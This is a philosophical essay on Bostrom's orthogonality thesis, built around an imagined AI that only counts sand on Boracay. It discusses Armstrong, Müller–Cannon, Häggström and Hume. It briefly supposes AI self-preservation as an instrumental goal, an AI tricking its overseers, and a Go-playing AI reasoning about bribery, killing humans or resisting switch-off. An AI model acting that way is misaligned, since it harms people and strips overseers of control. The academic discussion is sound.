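# Recognizing Structure Without Valuing It: Non-Human Intelligence and the Orthogonality Thesis

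## The question and the terms it needs

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagined an AI whose only ultimate goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a small island in the Philippines. He mentioned it in passing while warning against reading human motives into machines. Suppose this AI works out the basic physical laws of its world, reads and understands the code it runs on, and finds the theorems that limit what it can prove, then goes on counting sand as before.

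Is such an agent possible? More generally, could an intelligence accurately represent the deepest facts about its world, itself included, and attach no importance to them? The answer bears on several philosophical debates. Philosophers of mind dispute whether belief and desire are separate states, decision theorists dispute whether an agent's choices reveal the two separately, and moral philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether a person can see what is good and stay unmoved. Most people probably expect deep knowledge to bring some reverence or curiosity. Bostrom lists scientific curiosity and spiritual contemplation among the values stereotypically associated with wisdom, and argues that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence would share them.

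The sand-counter has a human forerunner in the political philosopher John Rawls's 1971 example of a man who wants to count the blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* (Bruckner 2016) treats his desire as the classic case of one that other people cannot make sense of. The philosopher John Danaher notes on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), that philosophers sometimes judge a person's motives when they judge his rationality, and would call a grass-counter irrational or mentally deficient, whereas economists generally use a thinner notion of rationality. Bostrom takes the thinner approach, using "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A sand-counter that forecasts the weather well and sends its machines to the right beach at the right hour is intelligent in this sense, whether or not its goal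 is worthwhile.

Characters like these are hard to imagine properly. Bruckner reports the philosopher Sharon Street's warning that intuitions about people with very strange desires carry no philosophical weight unless one has imagined those people fully and accurately. A man who counts grass still gets bored and hungry, and much of what seems sad or absurd about him comes from those facts. The sand-counter doesn't get bored unless somebody builds boredom into it. To imagine it properly, one has to say exactly what it knows, what it wants and what else is going on in it, which takes some vocabulary.

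### Structure and recognition

*Structure* means a world's laws, its parts and the relations among them, including the facts about the agent itself. One example is that the moon's gravity raises the tides on Boracay's beaches.

*Ultimate structure* covers four kinds of fact:

- the basic laws of the agent's world;
- what the agent consists of and runs on, which for the sand-counter means its processors and its code;
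- the limits on what it can prove or know, of which Gödel's incompleteness theorems in mathematical logic are the best-known example;
- the origin of its own goals.

The origin of an agent's goals belongs beside the laws of physics, since an agent that knew everything about its world except why it wanted what it wanted would have a large gap in its knowledge. Bostrom mentions two such origins for artificial agents. Designers may set the goal, or a digital copy of a human brain may inherit the motives of the original. Suppose the sand-counter knows that a programmer typed the name of the island into a file and could as easily have typed another.

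In everyday speech "ultimate" suggests importance as well as depth, but here it means only depth. A fact is ultimate if many other facts depend on it and it depends on few or none of them, whether or not anyone should care about it.

*Recognition* means having an accurate representation of something and using it in inference. The sand-counter recognizes the tides when it infers from a tide table in its memory that the low flats will be dry at ten o'clock, but not if it merely stores the table unread. Recognition in this sense requires neither awe nor approval, which matches how philosophers ordinarily talk about belief. Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* treats belief as a purely representational attitude, so ascribing a belief to someone does not yet ascribe any feeling about the thing believed. If we defined understanding so that nobody grasps a thing until they care about it,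 the sand-counter would be impossible by definition, and the question would become whether anything forces us to accept that definition.

### Goals, credences and utilities

A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake. Some writers say "terminal" instead of "final". To pursue something in this way is to place *final value* on it. An *instrumental goal* is what an agent pursues only because it helps with something else. The usual way to tell them apart is to keep asking why, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), where a chain of questions about why it is good to help people in need runs on until the only reply left is that something just is good. The same can be done with the sand-counter. Why does it study the tides? To learn when the flats are dry. Why does that matter? Because dry sand is sand it can count. And why count? At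 this point the explanation in terms of its goals runs out. (There is still a causal explanation, the programmer's afternoon, but that tells us how the goal got there and names nothing further that the counting is for.)

An agent can value survival as an end in itself or as a means to something else. Humans seem to place some final value on staying alive. Bostrom points out that an artificial agent may place no final value on its survival and still protect itself, because it usually can't achieve its goals if it no longer exists.

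The topic here is what an agent values, while much of the philosophical literature on final value concerns what really is good. The sand-counter can place final value on its count even if the count is worthless. "Final" is also easily confused with "intrinsic". In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) use "intrinsic" for value that depends on a thing's internal properties and "final" for value as an end. The sand-counter illustrates why one might want both words. It would have no interest in a grain on some other beach, even if that grain matched a Boracay grain in every internal property, because what it cares about for its own sake depends on where the grain lies.

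The remaining two terms come from decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. A *credence* is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 percent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. If the sand-counter has not finished counting and has no evidence either way, its credence that the number of grains is odd should be 0.5.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. A cook deciding whether to add one more egg, which may be rotten, to an omelet faces three possible outcomes in the example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses: a large omelet, a small one or a ruined one. Presumably the large one gets the highest number and the ruined one the lowest. For the sand-counter, let the utility of an outcome simply be the number of grains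 it has counted. The standard theory then combines credences and utilities into the *expected utility* of an act:

EU(act) = p(E₁) × u(x₁) + … + p(Eₙ) × u(xₙ)

Here E₁ to Eₙ are the possible states of the world, p is the agent's credence in each, and u(x) is the utility of the act's outcome in that state.

Suppose the sand-counter must send its machines either to the low flats or to the dunes. On the flats they will count 10 million grains if the tide is out and none if it is in. On the dunes they will count 6 million either way. If the sand-counter's credence that the tide is out is 0.5, the flats have an expected utility of 5 million and the dunes 6 million, so it sends the machines to the dunes. Now suppose it can check a tide table first. Half the time it will learn that the flats are dry and count 10 million grains there, and the other half it will go to the dunes and count 6 million.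 Its expected utility before looking is 8 million, which is 2 million more than without the table, so the table is worth 2 million grains to it.

The standard measure of the value of information is what an agent can expect from its best decisions with the information, minus what it can expect without it. Bostrom notes that information has zero value if the agent knows it will never affect any of its decisions. If the limits of proof will never affect a choice about sand, then a theorem about those limits is worth nothing to the sand-counter, however deep it is. Bostrom adds that the measure rests on idealizations, including the assumption that the agent does not value knowledge for its own sake. Because of that assumption, the measure cannot establish that an intelligence would be indifferent to deep theorems.

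It also raises a difficulty about how the sand-counter came to know so much. An agent that does not value understanding has no general reason to seek knowledge it cannot use, and it may prefer to have less knowledge when that knowledge takes a lot of resources to acquire or keep. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. The sand-counter might still learn physics to build better sensors, and study its own code to find faults that could spoil the count. Alternatively, its makers may have supplied the knowledge before it began counting.

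Theorists disagree over whether utilities measure something real, such as strength of desire, or merely summarize an agent's preferences. On either view the scale has no natural zero, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit set zero at different temperatures. Adding the same constant to every utility changes no preference. So "placing no value on a thing" has to mean being indifferent to it, that is, giving the same utility to any two outcomes that differ only in that thing, rather than giving the thing a utility of 0.

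### Four ways in which a fact can matter

A fact has *significance* for an agent if it matters to the agent in any of several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) opens with Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, find the thought of tea pleasant, and keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be ready to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Rival theories define desire by pleasure when the thing seems to be the case, or by attention that keeps returning to the reasons in its favor, and holistic theories require only enough of these features together. There is no need to choose among the theories here. In humans the effects mostly occur together, and the question is what happens in an agent where they might not.

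A fact can matter to an agent *as an end* or *as a means*. The size of the sand-counter's count matters to it as an end, because it acts to raise the count for no further purpose. The tides matter to it as a means. If a sea wall kept every beach on Boracay dry, the sand-counter would stop planning around the tides and would lose nothing it wanted.

A fact can also matter *as an object of attention*, in the sense that the agent keeps returning to it. Usually attention follows usefulness, but not always. Every plan the sand-counter makes relies on the fact that sand does not dissolve in seawater, and it may never spend a moment's processing on that fact. Conversely, a careless programmer might have left in a routine that sends one percent of its computation back to the prime numbers every night. The primes would then hold its attention while serving no goal it has. (T. M. Scanlon, who proposed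 the attention-based account of desire, asks for more than this. The thought must keep occurring in a favorable light, and the primes need not appear to the sand-counter in any light at all.)

Finally, a fact can matter *as an object of feeling*. The sand-counter, as described, may or may not feel anything when the count goes up, and it would pursue the count just as efficiently if it felt nothing. Conversely, the philosopher Galen Strawson holds that one can conceive of creatures with no disposition to act at all who would still feel pleasure and displeasure at how things seemed to be. He would say that such creatures have desires, while the action-based theory implies that they have none. This disagreement is a good reason to specify which kind of mattering one means before saying that a machine does or does not "care".

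Ultimate structure is a slightly awkward thing to call an end, because an end is normally something an agent can try to bring about, and no agent can bring about the basic laws of its world or make a theorem false. Philosophers of desire have met this problem before, in the case of someone who wishes that pi were a rational number. Defenders of the action-based theory may reply that this is a mere wish and not a true desire. Placing final value on ultimate structure is most naturally understood as wanting to know it for its own sake, or wanting to go on contemplating it once known. An agent could act on either desire. For example, it could give up an hour of counting to look more closely at a law it already understood well enough for every practical purpose, which the sand-counter never does.

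### The three questions

The problem introduced with the sand-counter contains three questions, and an argument that settles one may not settle the others.

1. Can an intelligence recognize the ultimate structure of its world and place no final value on it?
2. Can it do so while having no final values at all?
3. Does recognition itself produce valuing?

The sand-counter is a test case for question 1, which is whether the structure an intelligence recognizes could matter to it only instrumentally. The sand-counter has a final value, but that value is not directed at the structure it has recognized. It can still use that structure as a means. For example, physics that improves its sensors matters to it a great deal.

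Question 2 concerns an agent with the sand-counter's whole picture of the world but no goal. In decision theory, this agent has a flat utility function, which assigns every outcome the same number. By the formula above, every act then has the same expected utility and no information has any value. The agent would have no reason to consult the tide table and no reason not to. It is far from obvious whether such an agent could still draw inferences, or could have learned anything in the first place, and the possibility of the sand-counter would not show that it could. Bostrom's thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. It concerns agents that have some goal, so it bears on question 1 but not on question 2.

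Question 3 is about what recognition does to an agent, and it has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, any intelligence that recognized the ultimate structure of its world would necessarily come to value it, in which case the answer to the other two questions is no. On the weak reading, recognition tends to produce valuing in some kinds of mind, perhaps including ours. Sand-counters could still be possible, though they might be rare. On other proposals, recognition produces a new final value unrelated to physics or proof. The philosopher Michael Smith, for example, holds that a person who believes he would want something if he were rational will tend to start wanting it for its own sake. If that held for every intelligence, a sand-counter that concluded that a rational agent would want something besides sand would tend to start wanting it too.

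## What the orthogonality thesis claims

"Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary," Bostrom writes. "More or less any level of intelligence," he adds, "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal." Orthogonal lines are lines at right angles. He pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, on which each point represents a logically possible artificial agent. The sand-counter is one such point. Somewhere along the intelligence axis there is a duller sand-counter that forgets the tides and loses its machines to the sea, and elsewhere on the graph there is an agent exactly as clever as the sand-counter that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. (The picture is loose, since goals have no natural order in which to line them up.)

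Bostrom thinks people underrate this variety because they have met so few kinds of mind. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but their brains had nearly the same architecture, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. We base our sense of what an intelligent being must want on a small part of that range.

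### "More or less" and "in principle"

The qualifier "more or less" allows for some pairings that may be impossible. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motivations. An agent's motivations may also have to be connected to its decision-making before they count as its own, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. If the sand-counter's disk held a file reading "protect the coral" but its planning never used that file, protecting the coral would not be one of its goals. A mind that can rewrite itself may also change its position on the graph. Bostrom's example is an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not remain intelligent for very long.

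His Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says more bluntly that the thesis is false if taken literally. He adds the case of a goal so complex that describing it takes five planets' worth of material. In another of his examples, an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. A Gödel statement is, roughly, a truth that a given consistent system cannot prove, so each gain in intelligence would give the agent a new statement to prove. Armstrong sets such cases aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence. He concentrates on high intelligence because it is always possible to make an agent less intelligent.

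The thesis also covers goals that nobody could achieve. For example, an agent can want to disprove modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". It will soon realize that this requires proving classical logic inconsistent, and it can start working on that.

None of these exceptions rules out counting sand as a goal. The goal is short, easy for the agent to check, and unrelated to the agent's intellect. The exceptions do not depend on whether a goal is worth pursuing.

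"In principle" means that the pairings are logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human in nearly every domain) an arbitrary goal need not be easy in practice, even for people who know how to build one. So a century of failed attempts to build a sand-counter would not disprove his thesis.

### Why intelligence and not rationality

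Bostrom avoids the word "rational" because some philosophers require a rational agent to have reasonable ends. He illustrates the point with a man Derek Parfit imagined in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The man cares equally about the quality of his experiences on every future day except Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all until they arrive. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone does. He would therefore choose an operation without anesthetic next Tuesday over a pinprick next Wednesday.

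Parfit argued that a preference like this is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and asks us to grant only that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. The man may have compared the surgeons, read the calendar correctly and predicted exactly how much the operation will hurt.

The man is also a small human example of recognition without valuing, since he accurately foresees his Tuesday pain but gives it no weight in his plans. It is uncertain how much he proves, because Parfit stipulates that the indifference is a bare fact about him. Street's warning about very strange desires also applies, since we may not have fully imagined someone who foresees agony in detail and does not care about it.

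"Intelligence" may not be a neutral word either. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that it is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, because deciding which behavior counts as intelligent involves judging which behavior is desirable. This seems right about the everyday word. Bostrom can reply that he has stipulated a meaning, and Armstrong would prefer "efficiency" but keeps "intelligence" because the term is well established. But under this stipulated meaning, the thesis implies nothing about wisdom, or about any richer kind of intelligence that includes good judgment about ends.

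### If Hume was wrong about motivation

The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. If he was right, nothing the sand-counter learned could by itself give it a new motive. Bostrom welcomes this support but thinks the thesis could be true in any of three ways even if Hume was wrong.

One way the orthogonality thesis could hold even if beliefs can motivate by themselves is that the agent has standing desires strong enough to override that motivation. Understanding the laws of physics might make an agent want to contemplate them, but it would go on counting grains of sand if its desire to count were stronger. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, disputes this. It grants that we can imagine a smart paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with an absurd goal, which turns everything it can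 reach into paperclips. But it asks whether an agent 100,000 times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would work out that some things aren't worth doing, much as we would expect it to work out that evolution is true. The comparison assumes that an agent can discover as a fact that something isn't worth doing, and that the discovery would motivate it, both of which moral philosophers dispute.

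The thesis could also hold because an agent can be highly intelligent without having the motivating beliefs. Even if anyone who fully understood the objective moral facts would have to act on them, an agent might plan impeccably while lacking the faculty needed to understand them.

An intelligence might also be so alien that nothing in it works like human belief or desire. Bostrom suggests the more neutral name "optimization process" for such a system. If people could build one to pursue any given goal, the thesis would be true of it, however human motivation works.

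Any of these would save Bostrom's thesis, but they do much less to show that an agent can recognize something without valuing it. The agent with the overriding desire still places some final value on the laws of physics, only less than it places on sand. The agent without the motivating beliefs does not recognize the thing it was supposed to be indifferent to. Recognition also requires a representation that the agent uses in inference, and it is unclear whether the optimization process, which has nothing like beliefs, would have one.

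The sand-counter example therefore requires a claim closer to Hume's view than the orthogonality thesis requires. The claim is only that beliefs about physics, code and proof cannot create a final value on their own, so someone could accept it and still hold that *moral* beliefs motivate by themselves.

### Curiosity as an optional goal

Bostrom's point that an agent might not value understanding for its own sake also applies to the coherence of its beliefs. If its credences break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look favorable but together guarantee a loss. An agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, has little reason to fix every inconsistency.

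Bostrom argues that we cannot assume a superintelligence will have values such as scientific curiosity, spiritual contemplation, benevolence, humility and a taste for refined culture. He allows that people might deliberately build one that does, but he thinks it is no less possible, and probably technically easier, to build one that places final value on nothing but calculating the decimals of pi. On this view, a mind at almost any level of ability may or may not value curiosity. A superintelligence could have contemplating the laws of physics as its only final goal, and so could a rather dim machine.

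The thesis implies that the answer to question 1 is yes, an intelligence can recognize the ultimate structure of its world and place no final value on it, but only if we also assume that a skillful enough predictor could learn that structure. We need this assumption because Bostrom's thesis is about which goals can be combined with a skill, whereas recognizing the structure of the world means having particular pieces of knowledge. The assumption is hard to doubt for the laws of physics and the agent's own code. But if some deep fact could be grasped only through a special faculty of insight, the thesis could be true and we still would not know whether an agent could grasp that fact and remain indifferent.

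The orthogonality thesis does not settle question 2, whether an intelligence could have no final values at all. Means-ends reasoning needs an end, so having no goal can't be treated as the limiting case of having any goal, even though a flat utility function is formally a utility function like any other. Armstrong notes that he has to assume his AIs have goals. By his informal test, an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. We have no reason to expect an agent with a flat utility function to pass.

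Question 3 was whether recognition itself produces valuing. If the thesis and the proviso are true, recognition does not necessarily produce valuing. It might still tend to do so in many kinds of mind, because the thesis is only about which agents are possible, not how common they are.

### Possible, no harder, and likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is Bostrom's existence claim, which is that at least one possible agent has the goal in question. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky edited with others, stresses that not every agent design need be able to have that goal. One exception is AIXI-tl, a computable variant of AIXI, which is a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes reward. AIXI-tl can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward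 signal, so it would be hard to make it care about sand rather than sensor readings that indicate sand.

The number of possible minds gives some support to the existence claim. If a million bits specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and each is another chance for a claim beginning "some mind has..." to be true. A skeptic can object that the same argument would equally show that some minds believe 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital partly accepts this objection, saying that the number of minds alone supports only an "ultraweak" version of the thesis, since minds with such a belief might be feeble or defective. However, a false belief about arithmetic makes an agent's predictions less accurate, while an agent that prefers paperclips can still correctly calculate what each plan would lead to.

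Strong orthogonality is the stronger claim that an agent pursuing a goal faces no difficulty beyond what is inherent in the goal itself. Arbital explains it by supposing that aliens offer us great wealth for every paperclip we make. If the aliens instead paid us for every grain of sand counted on Boracay, people would have no special intellectual trouble with the job. They would study tides, build sensors, and keep themselves fed. According to strong orthogonality, an agent that wanted the count for its own sake could do at least as well as people paid to do it. Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but that is no objection to the claim.

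The claim would be false if the sand-counter could keep counting only if some defect stopped it from realizing how pointless counting is. A hired counter would need no such defect and could become more intelligent. This version of the thesis matters most for the sand-counter, which understands itself completely, so a gap in its self-knowledge cannot explain why it keeps counting.

One objection is that an agent with no curiosity would neglect electromagnetism and fall behind more inquisitive rivals. The reply on the Arbital page is that anyone who makes this objection is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the agent does. An agent at least as good at planning would see that research leads to more paperclips and would do it for that reason. This reply is convincing for an agent that can already estimate what research is worth, but less so for a limited agent early in its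 learning. Nobody can tell in advance which odd observation will turn out to matter, and simply liking odd observations may guide the agent's research with less computation than estimating the value of each one.

Some researchers doubt strong orthogonality. Arbital reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano assigns significant probability, though below 50 percent, to the view that only some feasible goals would remain stable when a powerful but resource-limited system reflected on itself. In the comments, he calls 99 percent confidence in the thesis far too high, at least if it requires agents with arbitrary goals to be about as efficient as any others. He would go as far as "very likely" if half the efficiency were enough. Heylighen (2026) raises a more basic objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that an intelligence separated from values would have no way to tell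 what is relevant and would be overwhelmed by possibilities.

The existence claim is separate from any claim about which minds people are likely to build. It could be true even if every AI anyone ever built loved mathematics. "Orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated", and on that reading an agent's intelligence would be no evidence at all about its goals. Bostrom does not argue for this, and his suggestion that simple goals are easier to build than human ones points the other way. Heylighen holds that the thesis does not apply to large language models, because they absorb human values from the same text they get their knowledge from. If he is right about them, that still does not rule out a sand-counter of another design.

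The existence claim does justify not taking good goals for granted. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis as the claim that training a very capable AI system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

### Armstrong's defense

Armstrong argues for the restricted thesis in three steps, from agents that exist only on paper to agents that humans might build.

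He begins with theory. Any measurable goal can supply a reward signal, and AIXI pursues whatever reward signal one plugs into it, better than any other agent up to a finite constant. No computer could run AIXI. But imagine that an agent with AIXI's powers, wanting the sand on Boracay counted, set out to design a machine that could exist in our world and do the job. If the design would succeed, then such a machine is possible, whether or not the designer is. To deny the thesis for this goal, Armstrong argues, one has to accept all of the following:

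- No efficient algorithm with the goal of counting the sand can exist in the real world.
- A designer with unlimited intelligence, time and resources who shared the goal would fail to produce one.
- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and extensive knowledge of AI.
- No human or alien society, however motivated, could itself get the sand counted.
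- No course of training by reward, and no evolutionary or environmental pressure, could produce an efficient intelligence with that goal.

He says that the later items follow from the first and show how strong it is. Under the fourth, a society could count sand in return for alien wealth. It would pass his informal test for having that goal, since it would end up with a count from almost any starting position, but its citizens could still read about cosmology with delight. The example therefore shows that sand could be counted efficiently, without showing that the counter would be indifferent to everything else it knew.

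Armstrong next considers AIs of roughly human ability. If the AI has a separate, explicit utility function, its builders can replace it with another. For other designs, he points to the range of human motives, from saints to serial killers to what he calls instinctive accountants. He thinks that if a single human ever had some goal, we could build an AI with a similar one and then use rewards to push it to extremes. Something pursued only as a means can also become an end. A person with a gun to their head will do almost anything, with no change in intelligence, so one could combine the gunman and the victim in a single program, where a simple routine checks progress toward a goal and punishes the rest of the system for falling short. The sand-counter could be a machine of this sort, but then part of it would have the goal of avoiding punishment, and only the whole system would have the goal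 of counting.

Armstrong turns last to superhuman AIs and separates two ways of denying the thesis. *Incompleteness* means that no superintelligence humans design could have goals from certain large categories. *Convergence* means that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals. He observes that designers who suspected convergence was coming would work hard to prevent it, so its defenders must hold that the designers would always fail. He also quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

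Armstrong's most interesting argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If a human-level AI with the goal of getting the sand counted can ask the Oracle what would result from each available action and pick the best, the two together are a superintelligent sand-counter. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that nobody can build an Oracle. Armstrong adds that they must also believe that a superintelligence would always trick its overseers, however careful they were, and that no method anyone could think of would constrain its goals. The argument doesn't specify what goals the Oracle itself has, if any. An Oracle with no goals would be the kind of intelligence that question 2 is about.

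Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents we could build, not to have proved it, and he admits that his argument works less well against incompleteness. This matters for the sand-counter because someone can think that deep understanding always brings at least a little love of truth without believing in convergence. On this view, superintelligences could differ enormously, but none could have goals that leave out truth altogether, as the sand-counter's do. That is a form of incompleteness, and much of Armstrong's list is aimed at the stronger claim of convergence.

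### One sense of "intelligence" or two

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's sense but object to its use in the standard argument that AI threatens human existence. The first premise of that argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise requires *general* intelligence, the kind humans have but to a greater degree, while the second holds for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow.

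They think that if both premises use general intelligence, orthogonality loses its plausibility, because general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. They note that a human brought up to count grains of sand could think about that goal and revise it. They think the argument also fails if both premises use instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. A machine becomes dangerous only when it can reason about things outside its task and recognize, for instance, that it will lose if somebody switches it off. But they see no reason why a machine that can do this would never ask whether winning is worth it.

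Müller and Cannon imagine an improved "AlphaGo+++" and list the thoughts it is supposed to be able to have. It can think that bribing its opponent would secure a win and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but apparently not that some things are more important than winning at Go or that some goals are better than others. They find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts and rule out the last two.

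Their challenge is serious for the sand-counter, which knows how arbitrarily its programmer chose its goal. That knowledge should prompt an intelligence to ask whether its goal is good, if anything would.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, and leaves open how often it would. He expects it to revise them only in unusual circumstances, because an agent weighing a new goal will judge it by the goal it already has. He cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he sees no reason to recognize a second kind of intelligence.

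Häggström distinguishes two ways a proposition can be accessible to an agent. It is *weakly accessible* if the agent can consider whether it is true, and *strongly accessible* if the agent can also conclude that it is. Everything humans can consider is weakly accessible to a superintelligence. The same is not true of strong accessibility, because greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach. A very intelligent agent will not conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. According to Häggström, "killing all humans has negative utility" may also fail to be strongly accessible. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, negative utility means fewer wins, so the sentence is false if killing all humans leaves the number of wins unchanged.

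On its own, that reading seems too convenient, since a superintelligence would know that humans mean something else by such words. Häggström also considers the case where "negative utility" means more violations of the Ten Commandments, or less pleasure and more suffering in the world. The machine can then agree that the sentence is true and answer "so what?" This is a better reply, and it fits the sand-counter, which can agree that its goal is arbitrary, describe the programmer's afternoon in detail, and continue counting.

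Müller and Cannon had anticipated a similar answer, that an AI might see that its goals are not the ones it should pursue and still lack any motivation to change. They ask whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation and whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether, but they leave both questions open.

Häggström concedes that his case would mostly fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and would then have to obey. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is skeptical of it. But he admits that some of his reasoning is circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal like making paperclips.

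He also describes a middle position, which he credits to comments from Armstrong. An agent's goal may change as the agent reflects, and the positions differ on which goals it could finally settle on. If orthogonality is true, it could settle on almost any goal. If the Tall Order is true, it could settle only on the goal that objective morality prescribes. But the number of possible final goals might also be somewhere in between. Whether a sand-counter is possible would then depend on whether counting sand was one of those goals, and we could not determine that from an argument about goals in general.

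## Belief and desire as different kinds of mental state

The sand-counter is possible only if learning the laws of physics does not by itself give every agent a new desire. The classic argument that learning alone cannot create desires comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), which also contains a second claim that readers easily confuse with the first.

### Hume on motives and on "ought"

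In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reason alone can never motivate action or oppose a passion. He divides reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration, as in mathematics, traces relations among ideas and affects our actions only through our judgments about causes and effects. For example, a merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay his debt. Probable reasoning discovers those causes and effects, but Hume says that knowing one thing causes another can't concern us if we are indifferent to both. He concludes that reason only directs an impulse that comes from somewhere else.

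This argument depends on Hume's list of what reason can discover. Someone who thinks reason can also discover that a thing is worth wanting will say the list is too short. Hume also argues that passions do not represent anything. A man's anger, he says, no more refers to another object than his thirst or his being more than five feet tall does. Only a representation can conflict with the truth, so reason cannot refute a passion. We may loosely call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a false belief or leads us to choose means that won't work. Otherwise, Hume says, even preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. By that standard, counting sand in full knowledge of cosmology is not contrary to reason either.

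Hume says that reasoning hardly ever brings pleasure or uneasiness, except in frivolous scholastic subtleties and in "the more sublime disquisitions of philosophy." So he expected people to enjoy some deep inquiries. On his theory, though, this enjoyment depends on human passions, and a creature without them could presumably follow the same reasoning and feel nothing.

Hume also observes, in *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, that writers on morality make statements for a while about what is the case and then suddenly switch to what ought to be, which is a new relation. Readers usually take him to mean that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports heated debate about what he meant by his main theses.

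The sand-counter example depends only on the claim about motives. Suppose the claim about "ought" is false, and a valid proof leads from the laws of physics to the conclusion that everyone ought to contemplate them. The sand-counter could check the proof, accept the conclusion and go on counting, unless accepting an "ought" necessarily brings some motivation, as motivational internalists hold. If the claim about "ought" is true, learning physics might still make an agent want to contemplate it without any inference, much as the smell of bread can make someone hungry.

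### Direction of fit

The sand-counter's goal is about a particular island, so it is hard to accept that desires represent nothing. Later philosophers kept Hume's separation without this assumption. The standard example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes down butter for that purchase, the mistake is in his record, and he should correct the record.

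A belief, like the detective's record, should change to fit the world, while a desire, like the shopping list, aims to change the world to fit it. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), Michael Smith restated it in terms of what each state tends to do. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to bring it about that p.

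Smith's version works for machines too. Suppose the sand-counter's memory contains the sentences "the low flats are dry" and "every grain on the north beach has a number". Its cameras then show water on the flats and unnumbered grains on the beach. If it deletes the first sentence and sends its machines to the beach, we can tell that the first was functioning as a belief and the second as a goal, even without finding labels for them in its code.

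Smith's definition does not explain belief in terms of anything simpler, because perceiving that not-p already seems to involve something like a belief. Some people also hold on to beliefs against all the evidence, and some fans stop wanting their team to win once it is losing badly. The word "tends" allows for such cases but makes the definition vague. Still, we can use it to describe recognition without valuing fairly precisely. The agent would have states about the laws of physics that respond to evidence as beliefs do, but no states that dispose it to seek out or contemplate those laws for their own sake.

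### Could one state be both?

Even if belief and desire have different roles, a single state might play both. Some philosophers call such states *besires*. For example, when a kind person sees a stranger struggling with heavy bags, seeing that helping would be good and being moved to help might be a single state of mind.

Smith's definition seems to rule this out, because no state can both disappear and survive when a person perceives that not-p. But a defender of besires can say that the two roles involve different propositions, so there is no contradiction. The state is a belief *that helping would be good* and a desire *to help*. It would disappear if the person discovered that the stranger had stolen the bags, but it survives when she notices that she hasn't helped yet.

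Humeans usually reply that a person can have the belief without the desire. A severely depressed person may still believe that it would be good to help but no longer want to. If she can lose the desire and keep the belief, they were two separate states. The defender can insist that depression has also changed her belief, so that she no longer grasps the good of helping as she once did. It is hard to see what observation would settle the disagreement.

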